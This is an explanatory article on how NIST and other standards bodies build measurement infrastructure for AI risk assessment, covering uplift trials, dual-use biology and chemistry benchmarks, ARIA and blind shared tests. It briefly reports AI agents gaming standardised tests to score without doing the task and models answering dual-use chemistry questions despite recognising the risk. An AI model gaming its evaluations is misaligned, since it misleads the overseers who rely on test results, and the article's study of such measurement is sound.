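# Standards bodies and measurement infrastructure for AI risk assessment

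## What a standards institute does, and why AI risk assessment needs one

A national standards institute is a public body that works out how to measure things and helps others measure them the same way. In the United States, this is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. Its field is metrology, the science of measurement, which covers units, calibration (checking an instrument against a known reference) and the estimation of error.

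AI risk assessment means estimating what harm an AI system could do and how likely that harm is. Governments ask, for instance, whether a new model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus or break into a power company's network. The answers come mostly from evaluations, which are planned tests of what a system can do, what it tends to do, and what a determined user can make it do. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare systems.

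Developers run many of these tests on their own models, with their own tasks and settings. The results may be good enough for an engineer deciding what to fix, but they are much less useful to an official deciding whether a company may release the model, because the official needs to know that another competent laboratory would have got roughly the same answer. Getting laboratories to agree this closely takes research. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman call this research AI measurement science, the study of the methods people use to assess the properties and effects of AI systems.

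### From measurement to regulation

Drink-driving law in the United States is a good example of how a measurement becomes a rule, because different people do each part of the job.

An instrument can't directly measure how dangerous a driver is, so scientists had to choose something it could measure, alcohol in the breath, and show that it was related to danger. In the 1960s, Robert Borkenstein and colleagues compared drivers who had crashed in Grand Rapids, Michigan, with drivers passing the same spots at similar times, and found that the risk of a crash rose steeply at higher alcohol levels. NIST sells reference solutions of ethanol in water with a certified concentration and a stated measurement uncertainty, meaning a range within which the true value should lie and the reasons for that range. Makers of calibration solutions can check their products against NIST's, and police technicians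 check breath testers against those products.

The next step is a written standard. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety agency, publishes specifications for breath testers that cover how accurate an instrument must be at given concentrations and whether other substances on the breath can distort its readings. The step after that is conformity assessment, which means checking that a product, process or laboratory meets a written standard. Engineers at a Department of Transportation laboratory test each type of instrument, the agency lists the types that pass, and state officials check the individual machines at intervals.

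Regulation comes only after this. State legislatures set the limit, which is 0.08 grams of alcohol per 210 litres of breath everywhere except Utah, and police and courts enforce it. Utah didn't need a new kind of breath tester when it lowered its limit to 0.05 at the end of 2018. How much alcohol is in the breath is a scientific question, but nobody at NIST decides how much is too much, which is a political question.

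A failure in the middle of this chain can invalidate every step after it. In 2023, Massachusetts's highest court ruled in Commonwealth v. Hallinan that prosecutors could not use most breath tests taken between June 2011 and April 2019, because the state's testing office had withheld records of failed calibrations from defendants. About 27,000 convictions and guilty pleas came into question. The legal alcohol limit was sound and many of the machines had probably been reading correctly, but nobody could show which ones.

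AI has parts of such a chain, but the early ones are the least finished. There is no standard unit, like the gram, for "ability to help with a biological weapon". The nearest thing is uplift, or how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. NIST published a draft guide to measuring uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), only on 24 November 2026, and is taking comments until 22 February 2027. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the federal government's current term for AI.) AI models are also harder to test than a breath sample. A model's score depends on how hard the tester works to draw out its abilities, and an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) may find a way to score well without doing the task. In a March 2026 briefing, NIST (2026) listed research by its own staff on how agents cheat in standardised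 tests, and warned that security benchmarks often make models look more robust than they are against attackers who adapt.

### What NIST does and does not do

NIST measures, publishes and convenes, but it does not license products, fine companies or order anyone to withdraw a model. The same is true of its AI work. According to the home page of its AI testing centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and helps industry write voluntary standards.

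Other bodies can make a voluntary NIST document compulsory, and encryption is the clearest case. NIST writes standards for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that does the encrypting. The Secretary of Commerce approves these standards, and federal law then requires federal agencies to use modules that meet them. NIST and a Canadian agency jointly issue the certificates, based on tests by accredited laboratories. (Accreditation is a formal finding by an authorised body that a laboratory or auditor is competent to do a stated kind of test.) This is about as close as NIST comes to controlling which products can be sold, and it applies only to government buyers, since a private firm can sell an uncertified module to anyone else.

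Whether an institute without compulsory powers suits AI depends on the purpose of the tests. Companies may be more willing to share unreleased models and awkward results with testers who cannot punish them. But they can also withdraw when a test goes badly, and any future licensing scheme could hardly depend on tests that developers are free to refuse. One option, modeled on the breath-alcohol arrangement, is to leave NIST as it is and give the compulsory powers to another body.

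Two parts of NIST do most of its risk-related AI work. The testing centre evaluates the most capable American and foreign models, with an emphasis on cyberattack, biology and chemistry. The Information Technology Laboratory, an older and broader research division, studies how to measure the trustworthiness of AI systems in general and helps write technical standards. NIST also described a task force, chaired by the centre, that includes the departments of Homeland Security and Energy, the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health.

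That task force is one of the better arguments for having a public institute do this work. Much of what the government knows about weapons is secret, and private evaluators cannot simply ask for it, although they are good at building tests and several work with NIST. A single company also has little reason to pay for a good shared measurement standard, because the standard would help every buyer, rival and regulator, including those who paid nothing.

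### The case for measuring first

An early and explicit argument for giving NIST this job came from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models and a company that NIST would be measuring. In April 2023 it published a short post, *An AI Policy Tool for Today*, and an accompanying memo, *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST*.

The company argued that AI systems sometimes gain abilities abruptly as developers train larger ones, that some of those abilities come to light only after release, and that researchers had no widely agreed way to assess the resulting risks. A safety threshold is of little use if nobody can tell whether a system meets it, so the company called measurement "both an enabler and a prerequisite to effective regulation". NIST had a century of practice and a record in AI, including long-running tests of face recognition software, but its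 AI staffing had stalled. Congress should therefore, it said, give NIST 22 more posts and another $15 million a year.

In the memo, Anthropic wanted NIST to catalogue the evaluations already in use, check whether they were scientifically valid, design better ones, and develop standards for finding vulnerabilities and for disclosure. It also proposed that NIST centrally run a voluntary testbed for language models, based on its face recognition tests, in which vendors submit their software and NIST runs it on its own images. Some of this work has since begun. By March 2026, NIST had drafted a document on the practice of automated evaluations and published two others, one on statistical models for analysing evaluation results and one on monitoring AI systems after deployment.

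Anthropic had an interest in its own proposal, but that doesn't settle much about whether its argument is right. It compared its idea with proposals for new regulatory agencies, mandatory compliance rules and a pause in AI development, and called its own simpler and "shovel ready". A company facing those alternatives has an obvious reason to like a voluntary testbed, especially one that would also let it show customers how it compares with its competitors. But Anthropic was asking for a public body to be in charge of measurement, which a firm determined to assess itself would not do. It also said that measurement was no panacea, and offered its proposal as a complement to audits and legislation.

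Governments can regulate a risk before they have a good way to measure it. New York banned driving while intoxicated in 1910, decades before police had a practical breath test, and juries convicted people on the evidence of slurred speech and a weaving car. Indiana did not write a blood-alcohol figure into law until 1939. The early laws were crude, but the need for evidence that would stand up in court was probably one reason people developed the instruments. Legislatures can likewise require AI companies to report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers or secure their models against theft without anyone scoring a model for dangerous abilities.

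A rule does need measurement when it depends on a level, such as a rule that developers must ask permission to go above a certain capability. The 2023 argument holds quite strongly for these rules, since a bad number in a statute can reassure people about a dangerous model or hold back a harmless one. But applying the argument to all regulation gives a legislature a reason to wait until the science is finished, which could take a very long time.

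### One centre, three names

The testing centre at NIST has changed its name twice in three years, and documents under all three names are still in use. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced its change to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had long been imposed in the name of national security. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would focus more on the potential of commercial AI while continuing to evaluate safety and vulnerabilities. Testing remained one of the centre's duties, though how such changes affect its independence is a separate question.

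The centre's third name followed from an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, which replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in the language of the federal government (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). In *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, Hendrix (2026) traces the idea to a July 2025 speech in which Trump said he could not stand the word "artificial". By late November, NIST was calling the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

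The new federal term "super intelligence" (SI) is easy to misunderstand, because researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, explains that SI means whatever US law already defines as AI, which is roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a proper definition for Congress, a period that ended on 28 November. For measurement, the category's breadth matters more than its name, because a regulator can't use a category that includes both a spam filter and the most capable model in the world to decide which of them to test.

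The centre's duties have changed less than its name. The list on the CAISSI page is nearly identical to the one the U.S. Department of Commerce issued in June 2025, except that "SI" replaces "AI" and two references to the Information Technology Laboratory now read "NIST staff". Both lists include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, a task that fits awkwardly with neutral measurement. The old vocabulary also survives in places. NIST's main AI page, *Super intelligence* (2017), has a new title but still links to the agency's "AI Risk Management Framework", a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI.

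### The other bodies

Britain's counterpart to the centre is the UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It tests advanced models and researches safeguards, and it has run joint evaluations with the American centre under both of that centre's earlier names. Like NIST, it has no power to license.

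Government institutes also work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK then became coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network finished its first guidance document in July 2026. UK AISI presents it as building on NIST's draft on automated evaluations, so American methods already have some influence abroad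 without any treaty or law requiring their use.

Institutes publish guidance, but formal international standards for AI come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), through a joint committee in which national delegations vote. NIST tries to influence that process early through its "zero drafts" project, in which it writes a first text, collects public comments and passes the result to standards bodies. It has started with outlines on testing and on documenting datasets and models.

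In Europe, the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC do the equivalent work. Their joint AI committee is drafting standards to support the EU's AI Act. These standards can in effect fill in the details of the law and carry more legal weight than anything NIST publishes on AI. Once the European Commission has cited one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to have met the legal requirements that the standard covers.

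### The parts of a measurement infrastructure

A working system for measuring AI risk needs these parts, and each leans on the ones before it:

1. A definition of what the test should measure, with evidence that it does measure that. The usual term is construct validity. For breath alcohol, the Grand Rapids study did this job.
2. Test sets and test environments that different testers can share, including some that developers have never seen.
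3. Procedures for running a test and reporting it. The hardest to pin down is elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and a large enough computing budget.
4. An estimate of the uncertainty in each result.
5. Comparisons between laboratories that have tested the same model, and written standards that record what they agree on.
6. Competent testers with enough access to the models, and enough distance from the companies that make them.
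7. A legal use for the result, such as a licensing threshold: a measured level, of training compute or of a dangerous capability, above which a developer needs official permission to proceed.
8. A rule for close calls. One option is a guard band, a safety margin between the legal limit and the measured value at which a tester will declare a pass.
9. Money that lasts, because tests go out of date as models improve and somebody has to keep replacing them.

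## Turning a risk into something that can be measured

NIST (2025) defines risk as a composite of how probable an event is and how serious its consequences would be. For an AI model, both depend on people and circumstances outside the model, so risk is not a property of the model alone. The same model can help one chemistry student study and help another cause harm. How much danger it adds also depends on what the user could already have done with a search engine and a textbook.

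Testers therefore measure something narrower, usually what a model can do, and infer the risk from that. Many disputes about AI evaluations concern this inference more than the scores.

### From a harm to a score, and back

Suppose a government worries that criminals with little training could use AI to shut down a power company. To turn the worry into a number, testers go through five steps:

1. They describe a harm scenario: who the attackers are, what they want to do and what they already have.
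2. They work out which capability the model would have to supply, such as finding a flaw in the company's software and writing a program that exploits it.
3. They design a task that they can observe and grade. They might build a practice network, plant a flaw in it and let the model try to retrieve a hidden file.
4. They turn the results into a score. A model that retrieves the file in 12 of 20 attempts scores 60%.
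5. They argue back from the score to the harm, and estimate how much more likely or more serious such an attack has become.

All five can go wrong, starting with a scenario that is too vague to test. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that testers specify the harmful outcome, the actor and what that actor already has, the bottleneck that the model removes, and the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. This approach measures marginal risk, which is only the danger that the model adds.

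The bottleneck matters because a model's impressive capability may not help with the step that holds attackers back. An amateur with a 50% chance of getting through each of a plot's five stages has about a 3% chance of finishing. A model that makes one stage certain raises that to about 6%. But if one stage is nearly impossible for the amateur and the model doesn't help with it, the plot will nearly always fail, however good the model is at the other four.

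The test task can also differ from the real one. A practice network usually has no security staff watching it, which makes the test too easy, while a missing tool can make it too hard. The score may be too high because the model saw the answers during training, or too low because testers gave the model poor instructions.

An average score can also hide the result that matters. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced MedChemBench, a set of 99 questions about designing medicines, in *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* Its GPT-6.2 Astra model earned 84.5% of the available marks. The model earned 95.4% on assembling molecular structures but only about half on choosing between compounds and on predicting numerical properties, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026). The overall score would have misled anyone who wanted to know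 whether the model could pick a promising compound. OpenAI cautioned that the results could not establish whether a model can discover drugs or improve decisions in the laboratory.

The hardest step is usually inferring harm from a score. The Grand Rapids researchers could count crashes and compare them with the alcohol on drivers' breath. Fortunately, there is no comparable record of AI-assisted power blackouts or poisonings, but this means nobody can check whether they become more common as scores rise.

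### Construct validity

A construct is an abstract quality that people want to measure, such as intelligence or the ability to help with a cyberattack. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct its makers say it measures. A mathematics exam written in French has poor construct validity for pupils who can't read French, even if the marking is flawless and every pupil would get the same mark if they retook it the next week.

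Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, distinguish construct validity from internal and external validity. Internal validity is whether a study correctly identified cause and effect among the people it tested. External validity is whether the effect would hold for other people, places and outcomes. They treat construct validity as logically prior, which seems right, because knowing what caused a change is no use if the study measured the wrong thing.

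Testers can collect evidence of construct validity even when the harm is too rare to count. Specialists can judge whether the tasks cover the work an attacker would have to do. Testers can also check that experts outscore beginners, and that two different tests of the same ability give similar answers. This evidence is weaker than crash data, but a test that fails these checks probably shouldn't support a legal decision.

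A test can also lose its value as models improve. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines benchmarks of dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. It applies item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker. Many tasks no longer helped distinguish between models. A harder group of tasks still did, and recent gains were concentrated among difficult tasks "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks". The method can identify questions that separate strong models from weak ones, but the link to real-world risk still needs separate evidence.

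### Three kinds of test

Testers have three main ways to collect evidence, and realism generally costs more.

| Kind of test | Cost | Realism | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks of knowledge or tasks | Cheap to repeat, but expensive to write and sometimes to grade | Low, usually with no human user | Comparing models, tracking change, screening for models that need closer study |
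| Uplift studies | High, with many participants working for hours or months | Medium, with real people doing stand-in tasks | Estimating what a model adds for those people on those tasks |
| Field tests | Moderate to high, and hard to control | High for everyday uses | Finding problems that nobody predicted |

NIST's draft guidance, as ExecutiveGov summarised it, recommends automated benchmarks for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time. It regards them as less effective for tasks that are subjective, change or involve people. Misuse usually involves people, so automated benchmarks may not measure it as well. *SciHazard* (2026), which presents a rival benchmark, criticises earlier tests of hazardous scientific knowledge for measuring factual recall instead of realistic scenarios. Longer written answers are more realistic than multiple choice, but someone has to mark them.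 *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies automated grading of language models' answers because specialist markers are expensive.

Researchers can't field-test the gravest harms by, for example, asking volunteers to make a weapon. For these harms, the most realistic option is usually an uplift study with a harmless stand-in task.

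### How an uplift study works

With NIST's guide to these studies, SP 2400-801, still in draft, researchers have mostly borrowed the randomised controlled trial from medicine.

Researchers start by recruiting people who resemble the actors in the harm scenario, often novices. They then randomly assign each person to a treatment group, which can use an AI model, or a control group, which cannot but usually has ordinary internet access. Without random assignment, the most motivated or skilled people might all choose the AI group, and the researchers would mistake the effect of the participants' motivation or skill for the effect of the model.

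Both groups attempt the same task. Researchers should choose the main outcome, such as the share of people who finish, before they see any results. Otherwise they can pick whichever measure happened to show a difference. Ideally, the people who judge the results don't know which group each participant was in. The uplift is the difference between the groups' results.

The number of participants determines how small an effect researchers can detect. Suppose 5% of people can finish a task with the internet alone, and a model would double that to 10%. By a standard calculation, a study needs about 435 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. In 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed the researchers behind 16 studies. The median sample was 110 people in total, and only three studies had more than 1,000. A typical study would therefore miss a doubling like this one more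 often than not.

AI trials face difficulties that drug trials don't. A drug stays the same throughout a trial, but a company may update its model or change its safety filters partway through. Members of the control group may use AI without permission, or without noticing, because so many everyday products include it. Participants also differ in how well they use AI, and the public is getting better at it. The interviewed researchers proposed remedies such as fixed versions of models, shared conventions for control groups, and training that brings participants to a similar level. A fixed version makes the experiment cleaner, but it will probably be out of date when the results are published.

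*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common framework for such trials. It takes four principles from an established scheme in social science (construct validity, internal validity, external validity and sound statistics) and adds a fifth, on transparency and repeatability. The fifth may be the hardest to follow in practice. Researchers expected never to publish three of the 16 studies covered in the interviews, because of security or commercial secrecy.

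### Two trials that seem to disagree

A pair of published biology studies shows how much depends on the choice of task.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a trial run in a physical laboratory from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, or with the internet alone, on tasks that together modelled a workflow from virus research. In the LLM group, 5.2% completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that chance could easily produce.

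Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With groups of that size, the researchers would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the model raised completion from about 7% to about 22%. The trial is decent evidence against a dramatic effect of mid-2025 models on completion of the whole workflow, but it can't rule out a doubling of the completion rate.

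*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) also compared novices with LLMs to novices with only the internet, but its participants worked on computers. The study covered eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, and people had up to 13 hours for the longest. It found that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as the control group, with a 95% confidence interval (a range that allows for chance) of 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert results for comparison.

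A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that a large multiplier can come from small numbers. Accuracy was about 5% without LLMs and 17% with them. That is a fair objection to the headline, but 12 more successes per hundred attempts could still matter a great deal to a regulator, though only if the task were the real bottleneck.

The two studies don't contradict each other, because a novice can get a correct answer on a computer and still contaminate a sample in the laboratory. The laboratory trial has better construct validity for the harm that worries governments if amateurs fail for lack of laboratory skill, and the computer study does if they fail at planning and troubleshooting. Both studies are also old by the standards of AI. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so its null result is weak evidence about the models of December 2026.

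A model's score when tested alone can be too high or too low as an estimate of what a person would achieve with its help. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices weren't getting the most from the models. In other cases, a person may supply judgement or physical skill that the model lacks.

### DualChem

The chemistry benchmark DualChem is a useful example because it combines a test of models with a small measurement of uplift and has a link to government. Scale AI, a company that builds data sets and evaluations, signed a research agreement with NIST's testing centre in February 2025, when the centre was still called the US AI Safety Institute. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) presents the benchmark as the first product of that agreement. A Scale executive told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark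 through CAISSI partnership*, 2026) that the government chose chemistry as the subject. The company kept the questions private so that models could not learn them.

DualChem has 600 questions, most of them written by chemists with advanced degrees, on subjects including molecular design, synthesis, purification and the handling of information. Either a legitimate researcher or someone with bad intentions might plausibly ask a model any of them.

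Scale tested more than 30 models. Their average accuracy was about 50%, and the best reached about 67%. Scale also gave questions to people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% without an LLM and about 48% with one.

The researchers looked at caution as well as accuracy. Models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use but answered it anyway. Their ratings of how serious the dual-use concern was agreed only weakly with those of human experts. Sehwag told FedScoop that she had expected models to refuse more when the risk was high and the benefit low, but that they did not.

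DualChem involves at least three constructs: chemistry knowledge, recognition of possible danger and refusal to help. A model could do very well on one and poorly on the others, so anyone who uses the results in a rule has to specify which construct the rule covers. Testers must also decide how to count refusals. If they count a refusal as a wrong answer, a model that often refuses will appear to know less chemistry than it does.

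A high accuracy score is good evidence that a model can give competent help with the kind of chemistry in the questions. The results with graduates strengthen that evidence, because they did better with a model. But the chemistry in the questions also has legitimate uses, and a pharmaceutical company would value a model with the same score. The graduates already had chemistry training, so their 16-point improvement doesn't show how much a complete beginner would gain. Causing harm would also take materials, equipment, practical skill and time without detection.

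Quantity is a particular problem in chemistry. A participant in the online discussion of *It's time we took chem out of chem bio* notes that a pathogen can spread by itself, while most chemical threats are more limited by how much someone produces and releases. Written questions are poorly suited to measuring whether an attacker could produce and release enough. A regulator could reasonably order closer tests because of a high DualChem score, but the score alone would be weak grounds for refusing a licence.

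### ARIA and its measurement trees

NIST has also tried combining several kinds of evidence in one assessment. Its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) ran a pilot, ARIA 0.1, on chatbot applications. Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, explained in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that the programme combines evidence because a single number is often not enough to describe how well such a complex system performs.

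The pilot's tasks were deliberately harmless. In TV Spoilers, an application had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, which stood in for protecting private or dangerous information. In Meal Planner, it had to respect a user's dietary needs, which stood in for risks that come with personalisation, such as harmful bias. In Pathfinder, it gave travel advice, and the concern was that it would state falsehoods confidently.

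Each application first responded to fixed prompts. People then tried to make it break its rules ("red teaming") and used it more or less normally ("field testing"). Expert annotators assessed 508 dialogues, and the testers answered questionnaires. NIST then combined the answers into a Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which runs from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk.

NIST calls the structure behind a CoRIx score a measurement tree. Individual answers are at the bottom, and scores for annotators and users, for each kind of testing and for the whole application are on the levels above. A reader who doubts the top number can follow it down to the answers that produced it. These are the upper levels for the three examples that NIST published:

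| Level of testing | Application A, Pathfinder | Application B, TV Spoilers | Application C, Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

In all three, the overall score equals the worst of the three results. For Meal Planner, a plain average would have given about 4.2 instead of 6.3. Taking the worst result is sensible for someone who fears a single bad failure, but it is a choice about how cautious to be, and a different choice would change the score even if the application stayed the same.

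Red teaming produced the worst result for Pathfinder, field testing for TV Spoilers, and fixed prompts for Meal Planner. A laboratory that used only one method would have missed the highest score in two of the three cases. Three examples are not many, and the methods drew on partly different questions, but the pattern supports using more than one kind of test. Experts and users also disagreed. In field tests of Meal Planner, the annotators' answers gave a risk score of 3.56 and the users' answers gave 2.03.

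The pilot was far from a usable safety test. NIST warned against comparing the three applications, since each did a different task. It had not yet worked out how to carry measurement uncertainty up the tree. It also matched the questions to the quality it wanted to measure only after testing, which weakens construct validity, though NIST may correct this by matching them at the design stage. Even the judgements at the bottom of the tree were difficult. When annotators considered whether an application had broken its rules, their uncalibrated answers included 185 "yes", 445 "no" and 111 "unable to determine". Withholding a plot twist also probably shows little about how a model protects dangerous information, which developers specifically train it to withhold.

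A later NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), published for comment in August, gives organisations a four-stage method for designing assessments based on their own objectives. Its name combines the abbreviation for "test, evaluation, verification and validation" with a reference to contests such as the decathlon. Once an organisation has designed an assessment, it puts the AI system through a set of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the qualities it wants to measure.

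This flexibility makes sense for a hospital or a bank choosing software, because each can test for what it cares about. It is much less helpful for licensing, because a regulator can't compare results if every developer designs its own decathlon. A licensing test would need a fixed set of events and fixed scoring.

### What capability tests leave out

A common objection to all this is that testers measure capability and then talk about risk. Capability is only part of risk, and a rough formula shows how much is missing. For one scenario, the harm that a model can be expected to add is about

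N × A × (p₁ − p₀) × H

where N is the number of people who would attempt the harm, A is the share of them who can reach the model and get past its safeguards, p₁ and p₀ are their chances of success with and without its help, and H is the harm from one success. (The formula is a simplification, since a model might also tempt more people to try or make each success worse.)

An uplift study estimates p₁ − p₀ for a stand-in task, while a benchmark gives only weak evidence about p₁. Neither measures N or H, and most provide little information about A. Two models with the same score can therefore pose very different risks if one is available only to vetted companies and anyone can download and modify the other.

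One reply is that the terms are multiplied together, so if a model adds almost nothing to anyone's chance of success, the added risk from that scenario is small whatever the other terms are. A low result from a thorough capability test is therefore reassuring by itself, while a high result is a reason to investigate the other terms. This reasoning is sound only if testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities.

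Testers can also measure safeguards separately, and some do. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* scores 54 models on how well their safeguards against chemical misuse withstand attack. Separate measurements are useful because safeguards can change overnight, and people can often remove them from a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) are public. Testers also can't assume that safeguards work. In Zhang and colleagues' computer-based biology study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

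The likelihood of an attack is the hardest part of the risk to estimate, because nobody has a reliable count of would-be attackers, and their number may change with a war or a new ideology. Defenders of capability testing can answer that this is a job for intelligence agencies, which can revise their estimates without anyone retesting a model. That division of labour is reasonable, provided that somebody combines the estimates with the test results. A law that bases licensing decisions on capability scores alone omits this step, and in effect treats every model as if it had the same attackers, access and safeguards.

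## Shared test sets and test environments

AI testing needs sets of tasks with known answers and simulated computer systems in which an agent can act. If a standards institute shares these, different testers can give different models the same test. But test sets can stop being useful within a couple of years, and an agent under test can do damage outside the test environment.

### What a reference material does

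NIST sells peanut butter as a reference material, meaning a substance measured so carefully that others can check their own measurements against it. The ethanol solutions used to calibrate police breath testers are another example. A food laboratory can buy a jar of the peanut butter, measure the fats in it and compare the results with NIST's certificate, which lists the amounts and their uncertainties. If the laboratory's figure is well outside the certified range, something is wrong with its instrument or its method. This check works only if the jars are practically identical, the contents stay stable until the expiry date, and NIST knows the true values better than its customers do.

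A held-back test set, meaning tasks that testers keep from developers, meets some of these conditions, because every model faces the same questions and the testers know the right answers. But nobody knows in advance how many questions a new model ought to get right, whereas the amount of fat in a jar can be known. An odd score could therefore come from the model, the questions or the way the laboratory ran the test.

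A reference model would be a closer equivalent to the peanut butter. NIST could keep a fixed copy of a model with public weights, test it many times and publish its score with a range. If a laboratory tested the same copy and got a very different score, its own set-up would probably be at fault.

A test set is a measuring instrument, but using it can spoil it. Once a developer has seen the questions, they are much less useful for testing that developer's next model.

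### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026 NIST launched a programme of shared, hidden tests called the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). In its road map, NIST (2026) offers to act as a neutral host for tests on data that nobody has published. The programme works like this:

1. A data provider, such as a research group, gives NIST an original dataset that other people can't get, along with a useful task to perform on it.
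2. NIST publishes a specification of the test but keeps the data in a closed environment. According to NIST's *FAQs*, it protects both data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a government category for material that is sensitive but not classified.
3. A model provider submits a model. Anyone who accepts the rules can take part, and NIST tests models in the order in which they arrive.
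4. NIST runs the model on the blind data and compares its answers with the correct ones.
5. NIST publishes the score, with a measure of uncertainty and the name of the organisation that submitted the model.

Data providers learn which models do best on their problem without having to run a test themselves, and model providers learn how their models compare with rivals' on data that none should have trained on.

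NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the three opening tests, all of which combine images with text. NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives scores for one example, an unnamed open-source model from autumn 2025. Lower scores are better on all three tests.

| Test | What the model has to do | Trials | Example model's score, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots (tiny structures that can hold single electrons) | Estimate the probability that an image shows one dot, two or none | 641 | Mean squared error 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
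| Human genome | Decide whether a list of genetic variants is correct | 10,000 | Average error rate 0.56 (0.55 to 0.57) |
| Public safety | Decide whether three video frames show a public safety event | 3,000 | Weighted cost 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) |

The genome result is poor. The example model's average error rate was above 0.5, which is the rate a model would get by giving the same answer every time.

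The public safety test shows how much depends on the scoring rule. People watched scripted videos and labelled them, and the model gets three frames and a fixed prompt. The formula that NIST (2026) specifies for the score comes to

miss rate + 1,980 × false-alarm rate

The figure of 1,980 is 20 × 99, because NIST treats a false alarm as 20 times as bad as a missed event and assumes 99 uneventful clips for every real event. With 3,000 trials, a single false alarm would add at least 0.66 to the score. The example model scored 0.07, so it must have raised no false alarms and missed about 7% of the events.

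An emergency dispatcher might well think that missing a fire is worse than wasting a few seconds on a harmless picture, and weighting these errors differently could change how the same models rank. A test of dangerous capabilities would require a similar decision about how bad it is to miss a dangerous model compared with flagging a harmless one.

None of the three tests measures a dangerous ability, and NIST warns against assuming that a model will do equally well on new data and tasks. For risk assessment, AITE is more useful as a rehearsal for tests of dangerous abilities. The same arrangement could hold blind questions about computer intrusion, for example, although classified material would need a more secure facility. NIST wants to reach hundreds of fully automated tests over four phases but has set no dates, and the pace depends on its capacity and the number of participants.

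### The face recognition precedent

AITE resembles NIST's tests of face recognition software, which have a much longer history. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* traces those tests to FERET, a government research programme that collected a database of faces. In the 2000 test, every system ran on the same standard images. By 2006 the organisers were using images that no developer had seen.

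*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) reports on 127 algorithms from 39 companies and one university. Each algorithm had to match a photograph of a person to another photograph of the same person in a large gallery. The main dataset had 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people. Developers sent NIST finished software at no charge, and NIST ran it on its own computers without looking at how it worked.

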